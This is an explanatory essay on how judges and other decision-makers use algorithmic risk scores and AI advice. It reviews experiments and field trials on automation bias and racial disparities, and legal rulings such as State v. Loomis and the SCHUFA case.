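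Noticing the bias may be the hardest part of correcting it. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 40% of group A and 35% of group B, although the two groups' cases are equally serious. If a judge reviews 10 files from each group, the tool will recommend jail for an average of 4 people from group A and 3.5 from group B. The table shows how often she would see each pattern of recommendations with this tool and with an unbiased one that recommends jail for 37.5% of each group.

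| Jail recommendations in her 20 files | Biased tool | Unbiased tool |
|---|---|---|
| More for group A | 50% | 41% |
| The same number for both | 18% | 18% |
| More for group B | 32% | 41% |

The judge can learn almost nothing about the tool's bias from the 20 files. In a sample that small, a tool biased against group A would look biased against group B about a third of the time. Someone would need nearly 1,500 comparable files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. A court's central office might collect that many, but an individual judge can't remember them all.

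People are better at catching mistakes they can see on the page. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which figures counted. Bias is often harder to spot than either kind of error, because every fact in a biased recommendation can be correct.

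### A hiring tool that favours one group

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would follow racially biased hiring advice. Their analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios across 16 occupations. Each scenario had five male candidates: two qualified white men, two similarly qualified men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and one clearly unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to pick three. The researchers dropped scenarios in which someone picked the unqualified man, so every remaining choice included two men from one group and one from the other.

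The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they either copied or reversed the preference for white candidates they had measured in three real language models. For severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates.

| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
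|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.3% | | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants chose both groups at about the same rate without AI or with neutral advice, although the 41.4% for low-status jobs may reflect a small difference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They resisted severe bias a little, going against it in 9% to 15% of scenarios.

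The 90% figure means that participants usually accepted both of the AI's recommendations and then had to take their third candidate from the other group, not that 90% of the people chosen were white. When severe bias favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each of the others about 55%, which is still a very large gap between similarly qualified people.

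However, the experiment's design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendations didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. Each participant also saw at most one severely biased set of recommendations, so nobody could have detected a pattern. The experiment is good evidence that biased advice can sway choices between similar candidates, but it doesn't show that people would choose a weak candidate over a strong one because an AI told them to.

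Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test seemed to make participants' choices less stereotyped. For example, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs rose by about 13%.

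Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to AI bias, but the evidence is weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the pairwise comparisons was. The pattern also combines scenarios with and without AI, and none of the reported significant results shows that the test changed how closely people followed the recommendations.

People with a low opinion of the AI resisted its bias only some of the time. Participants who said its recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as white men in high-status jobs, and by 49% when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers may resist mainly the bias they expect. Many recent models slightly favour Black names in hiring tests, a bias reviewers may not expect.

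### Unequal responses to a risk score

Green and Chen ran a similar test with bail decisions. They showed 554 online participants 25 real defendants each and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested if released. Some participants also saw a risk score, which the researchers built from age, type of offence and criminal history. The score was about as accurate as COMPAS and the PSA. All participants saw the defendants' race and sex, which the score did not use.

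The score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it, and 10.1% for the score alone.

To measure how strongly the score affected people, Green and Chen compared the average estimates of participants who saw it and participants who didn't:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average with it, and r is the score. If people who don't see the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, people who see it say 44%, and the score is 50%, then the score's influence is (44 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 0.7.

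When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for defendants of both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so people responded about 26% more strongly to a higher score if the defendant was Black. This disparity had only a small effect on the estimates themselves. Higher scores raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not quite statistically significant in the main analysis.

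Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%). Once the researchers accounted for details such as age, charge and criminal record, race had no significant effect on these departures. Participants seem to have added risk for a long criminal record that the score had already counted. A judge could make the same mistake without thinking about race, and it would affect Black defendants more because they had longer records on average.

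Participants also couldn't tell how fair the score was. Their fairness ratings were not significantly related to the gap in its false positive rates among the defendants they saw. Each participant saw only 25 defendants, so much of that gap would have been due to chance. More confident participants made slightly worse predictions.

### How advice changes the amount of evidence people want

A recommendation can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this by giving 290 people word puzzles. Participants looked at 16 words and decided whether the set contained a particular theme. Some had no help, and others had a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time.

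The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell yes from no (d′) from the amount of evidence the person wants before saying yes (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that the person finds, and F is the share of false themes that the person accepts. Z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In this invented example, two people are equally accurate but have different thresholds:

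| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real themes found (H) | 69% | 84% |
| False themes accepted (F) | 16% | 31% |
| Correct answers, if half the themes are real | 77% | 77% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the experiment, accuracy was about the same with and without AI, but AI recommendations lowered c, a measure of how much evidence people required. Compared with no help, a plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, even though explanations are supposed to help people question advice.

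In judging whether a defendant is dangerous, a lower threshold would mean jailing more people who would not have reoffended. The puzzles involved no racial groups, so the experiment can't show who would bear those errors. The errors might fall mostly on whichever group the tool flags more often. There is some evidence of a threshold shift in more realistic tasks. The NeurIPS talk summary *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes joint work with Green in which risk scores made participants in bail and lending experiments more averse to risk.

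### Different ways of presenting advice

One alternative is to show people evidence without a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who could explore the evidence this way did not differ significantly in their threshold from people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, versus 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate. A court could have a language model list the facts for and against release and leave the conclusion to the judge. That would avoid a biased recommendation, but the model could still leave out facts more often for one group.

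Another option is to make people decide before they see the advice, which at least ensures that they have a view of their own. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which every design led to unequal responses by race, but deciding first produced the smallest disparity. The same paper tested a system that learned when to give advice. With this system, the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants were similar to those with deciding first, and smaller than those of the risk score alone. Deciding first seems worth trying in court because it needs no access to the model, but it reduces the problem without removing it.

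A court could also warn people that a tool is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 members of the public decided whether to grant parole under three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between results for Black and white candidates, regardless of which race did better. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. The second row shows what chance alone would produce if every participant were right 60% of the time for both races.

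| | Alone (8 decisions) | AI advice (16 decisions) | AI advice and bias chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Racial gap in false positive rate | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. The gaps did shrink, but luck also had less effect on them. With eight decisions, each participant judged only four candidates of each race. Someone with no bias could easily get three right for one race and two for the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, these chance differences tend to even out. The researchers say a simulation before the study showed that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results. That is hard to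 reconcile with the second row of the table, where luck alone accounts for about 13 of the 15.5 points by which the accuracy gap shrank.

Another result looks better for the charts. When participants denied parole, they were right 45% of the time when working alone, 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. The 45% figure is odd, though, because half the candidates had reoffended and overall accuracy was 60%, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. Averaging over people who each denied parole only a few times, or never, may have lowered it.

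Even if the improvement were real, the study couldn't show that people correct a biased model, because its model wasn't biased. The researchers balanced the AI's recommendations across race, sex and actual reoffending, and they generated the bias charts at random. Participants agreed with the AI about as often when they saw the charts (57%) as when they didn't (59%). A better test would use a tool with a known bias, the same number of decisions in each condition, and a warning that was sometimes true. However, Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 hiring experiment in which people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias.

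The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people reject an AI's recommendation. Half of the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy was about the same. A court that requires a written reason for every override but none for agreement may discourage overrides in the same way. In the same experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the choice of reviewer may matter more than the reward.

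### From volunteers to professionals

The 90% rate in the hiring experiment probably doesn't apply to judges, but the difficulty of telling fair advice from biased advice probably does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were equally likely to follow a fair AI and a discriminatory one, though an early account by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) says they largely ignored the AI's advice. The lab's later account (2025) adds that a fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the effect of people's own prejudices.

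Judges may also be hard to influence. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign in field studies that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They also review a laboratory study in which volunteers changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. How closely people follow a tool seems to depend heavily on the task, so no single rate from an experiment can be used to predict what happens in a courtroom.

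Professional experience doesn't always help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both groups had a high-quality AI. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. The participants were not professionals, and the puzzles had little in common with a court file.

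Kaya and Bogers' own data are more encouraging. They studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a CV database and contact suitable people. They divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top candidates) | 0.70 |
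| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

The recruiters narrowed the AI's gap even though the system hid candidates' names, photos and gender. They may have done so just by judging the CVs for themselves, without trying to correct a gender bias. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs. The ratios also cover everyone with an available CV, including people who weren't qualified for the job.

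Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania also reduced a tool's racial gap. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a study of workers who decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Their decisions differed less between Black and white children than the algorithm's recommendations did, because they looked at each case as a whole and adjusted for what the algorithm couldn't take into account. A bail judge who hears from both lawyers may be able to do the same if she has enough time to form her own view of the case.

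## What judges do with risk scores in real courts

Judges often override risk scores, but their overrides don't reliably make decisions fairer. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, a judge who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) went against its recommendation in about a quarter of cases, and seeing it made no detectable difference to how often the judge was wrong. In Virginia, Black defendants got longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. A study of bail judges in one American city found that about 10% did better than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did worse.

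### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. A tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than judges. Even a tool that predicts better than judges won't help if they ignore it, or if they follow it mainly when it is wrong.

Published accuracy figures for risk scores are an answer to only the first question. A court that uses a score as decision support needs an answer to the third question, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on that question as still in its infancy.

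### Why tools and judges are hard to compare

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes enter the data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing the same problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a borrower the AI would have refused, but there was no record when the officer had refused someone the AI would have approved, because no loan was made. Court data can likewise show whether a tool stricter than the judge would have been right, but not whether a more lenient one would have been.

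A judge may have jailed someone because of information missing from the data, such as a threat he made at the hearing. If so, jailed defendants were more dangerous than released defendants with the same criminal record. An analyst who assumes that both groups would have behaved the same if released will then judge a lenient tool to be safer than it is.

Judges also have aims other than prediction. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high risk of rearrest may have misjudged the risk, or may think jail is the wrong place for a teenager. The decision looks the same in the data either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is worse in sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

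Laboratory studies avoid both problems by giving volunteers and a tool the same facts about past defendants whose outcomes are known. The volunteers have sometimes matched the tool and sometimes done worse. In the best-known study in which they matched it, they were told after each guess whether it was right, feedback that bail judges don't get.

### How judges decide without a tool

The alternative to a biased tool is a judge who may also be biased. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which professional judges were swayed by irrelevant numbers, the wording of a question and knowledge of how a case had turned out. Some also found bias against racial or ethnic out-groups, and others found leniency towards women. Studies of real decisions also suggest bias. Asylum judges differ enormously in how often they grant claims, even when courts assign the cases at random.

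Judges may also use less information than they think. In a 1975 study of bail, judges named a wide range of factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of participants.

Bail hearings make it easy for judges to rely on stereotypes. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* points out that mostly untrained bail judges have to decide on the spot, with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant. Removing a biased risk score could therefore leave a court with a different bias, though these findings don't show that a score would do better.

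### A simulated replacement for bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes the strongest case for algorithms over judges. Two of its authors, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, had also worked on the 2016 proof that fairness measures conflict. The paper's simulations suggested that an algorithm could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

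The researchers trained a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that the court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. This invented example shows why that helps:

| | Released, of 100 defendants | Later missed court or committed a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 20 |
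| Strict judge | 80 | 17 |
| Lenient judge's 90, minus the 10 riskiest by the algorithm's ranking | 80 | 13 |

Random assignment makes the two judges' defendants similar on average. The last row has the same release rate as the strict judge but four fewer failures (about 24% fewer). Everyone in that row was actually released, so their outcomes are known. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to make assumptions about outcomes, and they tried several.

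According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants.

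This inconsistency explains how an algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities. Judges do much worse on both than the best possible threshold would. Earlier simulations in Broward County, Florida, found that treating racial groups more equally led to more violent crime, but they compared each fairer rule with that threshold rather than with judges' actual decisions.

The gains still depend on several assumptions. "Crime" in the main analysis mostly meant missing court, although the simulations also reduced violent crime. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, but they may have had other aims. Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about those aims. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and that replacing judges' decisions where they made these mistakes would help. Whether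 replacing every decision would help depended on how a court weighed release against crime.

The simulation's biggest assumption is that the algorithm's choices take effect. It estimates what would happen if the algorithm replaced the judges, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same judges received the predictions as advice.

### A field trial of the PSA

The first field trial to test a risk score as advice took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the PSA scores and a recommendation in a random half of the cases. In every case, the judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every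 case, even when the judge didn't see it.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond from both | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail from both | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, and in 69.9% without seeing it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and seeing the recommendation led to a net increase in agreement of only about one case in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but that figure is for cases where the judge couldn't see it.

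Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation increased the use of cash bail in some cases and reduced it in others. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 52% with it shown. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the use of cash bail fell from 15% with the recommendation hidden to 11% with it shown. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants who got cash bail stayed at about 25%.

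To find out whether the judge made fewer mistakes, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels again. They treated two decisions as errors: requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who did cause trouble. Only the second error is visible in the data, but they could use the random split to measure the change in the first.

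Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of them without the PSA and 62 with it, unnecessary cash bail falls from 15 to 13. The researchers don't know that the total is 75, but they can assume it is the same in both halves, so it cancels:

change in unnecessary cash bail = (G − R₁) − (G − R₀) = R₀ − R₁

Here G is the unknown number of people who would cause no trouble. R₀ is the observed number who got a signature bond and caused no trouble without the PSA, and R₁ is the same number with the PSA. In the example, the change is 60 − 62, or −2.

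In the real data, showing the judge the PSA didn't significantly change either kind of error. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and when white defendants, non-white defendants, men and women were analyzed separately. The estimates were fairly precise, so the PSA probably didn't have a large effect on errors in this court, though a small one is possible. The researchers describe the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so experience with it could have affected decisions made without it, which would make the measured effect too small.

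*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, examined the fairness of the judge's decisions and found that the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences. It found some evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gender gap. The PSA doesn't use gender, so any such change would have come from how the judge responded to the scores.

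### Why the tool alone was harsher

The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had taken effect automatically. In most disagreements the PSA was stricter than the judge, so the data showed what happened without cash bail. For the rest, they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were close enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

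This pattern was especially strong for non-white defendants. For them, the PSA alone would also have made significantly more errors overall in predicting new crimes and new violent crimes. The judge therefore seems to have spared some non-white defendants unnecessary cash bail, but did so about equally well without seeing the PSA's recommendation.

Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge clearly did better if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 35% as bad as releasing someone who committed a violent crime. Below that level, neither was clearly better.

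The result partly reflects Dane County's policy. A local formula combined the PSA's scores with the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct to produce each recommendation. A more lenient formula would have recommended less cash bail with the same scores. The trial is therefore better evidence against automating this county's recommendations than against the PSA's predictions.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail, weighing the risk of unnecessary incarceration. It still recommended much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, in every racial and gender group. Newer models may do better, and Llama 3 had only the dozen facts in the prompt, without the information available to the judge at the hearing.

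### When recommendations have a larger effect

Recommendations can still influence judges, despite the trial's small effect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, examines a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. In *Who decides?*, an account of the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) notes that decisions changed even when the predicted risk stayed the same.

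Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the judge can point to a tool that recommended release. A recommendation could therefore affect the decision even if the judge learns nothing about the defendant from it.

Elections may also affect whether judges follow the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A court's override rate can therefore change a lot for reasons unrelated to the tool's accuracy.

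Older studies suggest larger benefits but are weaker evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration. If half of defendants had gone to jail before, this would lower the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for example because courts that adopt a tool often change other policies at the same time.

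### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

The best evidence on how judges use risk scores over several years comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative punishment for defendants who scored below a cutoff, but judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with almost identical defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

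Judges paid attention to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Sentences got longer for high scorers and shorter for low scorers, and total incarceration for nonviolent offences stayed about the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were developing automation bias.

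Judges may have had good reason to lose interest in the risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac report in their *Online Appendix* (2023) that the scores had an AUC of 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their machine-learning model used many more inputs, including race, and reached only 0.591. The defendants were all low-level nonviolent offenders, so few of them were easy to tell apart by risk.

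The appendix also shows which defendants got longer or shorter sentences than others with the same score. The table converts the appendix's estimates to percentages. The last column also adjusts for the sentence the guidelines recommended, the judge, and a second risk score that takes race into account.

| Defendant | Difference at the same risk score | Difference after further adjustment |
|---|---|---|
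| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |
| Young | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (not significant) | 7% shorter |

The leniency towards young people looks deliberate, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. It also limited what the tool could achieve, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac argue that in studies such as the bail simulation, researchers may mistake this kind of leniency for bad prediction.

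No accepted principle of sentencing could justify the longer sentences for Black defendants. About half of the gap disappears after the adjustments, and facts missing from the data, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, could explain some of the rest. A real difference in predicted risk is unlikely to explain it, because the second risk score already allows for one. Bias in judges' discretion probably accounts for at least part of the remaining gap.

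Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants before they had risk scores. Introducing the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

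Full compliance with the risk scores would have been an imperfect remedy. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In the 2019 version, they found weak evidence that it would also have slightly increased racial disparities. Judges' discretion protected young defendants and harmed Black defendants, so a rule against overrides would have removed both effects.

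### The few judges whose overrides help

Some judges improve on a tool's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies 62 bail judges in an American city. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10%, only about six judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

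To find out what these judges did differently, the researchers collected facts from case reports that the algorithm didn't use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this information helped predict the decisions of the successful judges but not the others. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be arrested again.

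Judges can easily make the mistake of relying on an out-of-state address, because it sounds relevant to whether a defendant will return to court. A court could use the research to tell judges which facts outside the score have predicted misconduct in its own cases and which have not. Nobody has tested whether this would help judges who override the score poorly to do it well, and six judges are too few to establish which facts are useful in other courts.

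### Overriding a tool and correcting its bias

Judges often override risk scores, whereas volunteers in the hiring experiment mostly followed severely biased advice. This may be because the volunteers were choosing between similar candidates, while a judge has information that the score leaves out, may have firm views about punishing young people, and has to answer for the decision.

The override rate also doesn't measure whether a judge removes bias. In a hypothetical example, a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups as high risk, and 50 of the flags in group A and 40 in group B are wrong. Judges jail each flagged person unless they override the flag. Two judges each override 30 of the 200 flags.

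| People jailed who would not have reoffended | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| First judge: releases 20 from A and 10 from B, mostly people wrongly flagged | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Second judge: releases 10 from A and 20 from B, at random within each group | 45 | 32 | 13 |

Both judges override 15% of flags, but the first nearly closes the gap and the second widens it. The first judge resembles the few successful judges in the bail study. The second judge's overrides are no better than chance and more lenient toward one group, and both faults appear in the field evidence.

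A court that wants to know which kind of judge it has would need to record every override by the defendant's group and then track outcomes. That would reveal only some of the mistakes. When a judge releases someone against a tool's advice, the court eventually learns whether the person returned to court and stayed out of trouble. But it never learns what a person jailed against the tool's advice would have done if released, so the harsh overrides that could add bias against a group are the hardest to check.

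## Why tools may inform a decision but not settle it

Courts and lawmakers in several countries have adopted roughly the same rule, which lets an AI tool advise on a decision about someone's liberty or livelihood but requires a person to make it. A person can ask about facts the tool never received and has to answer for the result. These are good reasons for the rule, but it achieves little if the person simply follows the tool's recommendation. The EU's highest court recognised this in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily enough. For a tool to inform a decision without settling it, the person using it needs a view of their own, and someone has to check whether that person's disagreements with the tool make decisions fairer.

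### What Loomis allows a judge to do with a score

The main American precedent is State v. Loomis, the challenge to a COMPAS score in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales, along with a caution that the score was for choosing treatment and supervision, not for deciding the severity of a sentence. The trial judge still cited the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

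In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence without a dissent. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The trial judge had such factors, as the tool's vendor, equivant, emphasises in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*.

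The court also required written warnings in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warnings cover the vendor's secrecy about the weights, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study at the time, questions raised in research about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and the need to keep recalibrating it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

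"Determinative" is hard to apply because any score that changes a sentence has determined part of it, and a score that never does so is useless. Suppose the rest of a defendant's record could justify anything from four to six years, and a high score leads the judge to choose six. The judge can truthfully list other factors that support six years, so an appeal court would see nothing wrong, although the score may have added two years. If COMPAS overstated that defendant's risk, the rule would not have protected him.

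In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report on the ruling, law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, all else being equal, a high score makes it much less likely that someone will avoid prison or get the minimum sentence. The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may be too harsh on minorities still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score is wrong, or by how much.

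### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court treats the restriction as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

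A company could try to use the word "solely" as a loophole by having an employee click "confirm" on every output. The court made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A German woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA refused to reveal the weights. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

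That conclusion depended on how banks used the score. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the German court had said a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have to ask a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA's formula worked.

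The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and how often a person agrees with a tool is a poor measure of reliance. In the Dane County trial, in most of the cases where the judge agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the judge would have done so even without seeing its recommendation. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed 5 outcomes. If it would have refused only 30, the score changed 65. An applicant can't tell which is the case, but the bank could find out by having staff decide some applications without the score.

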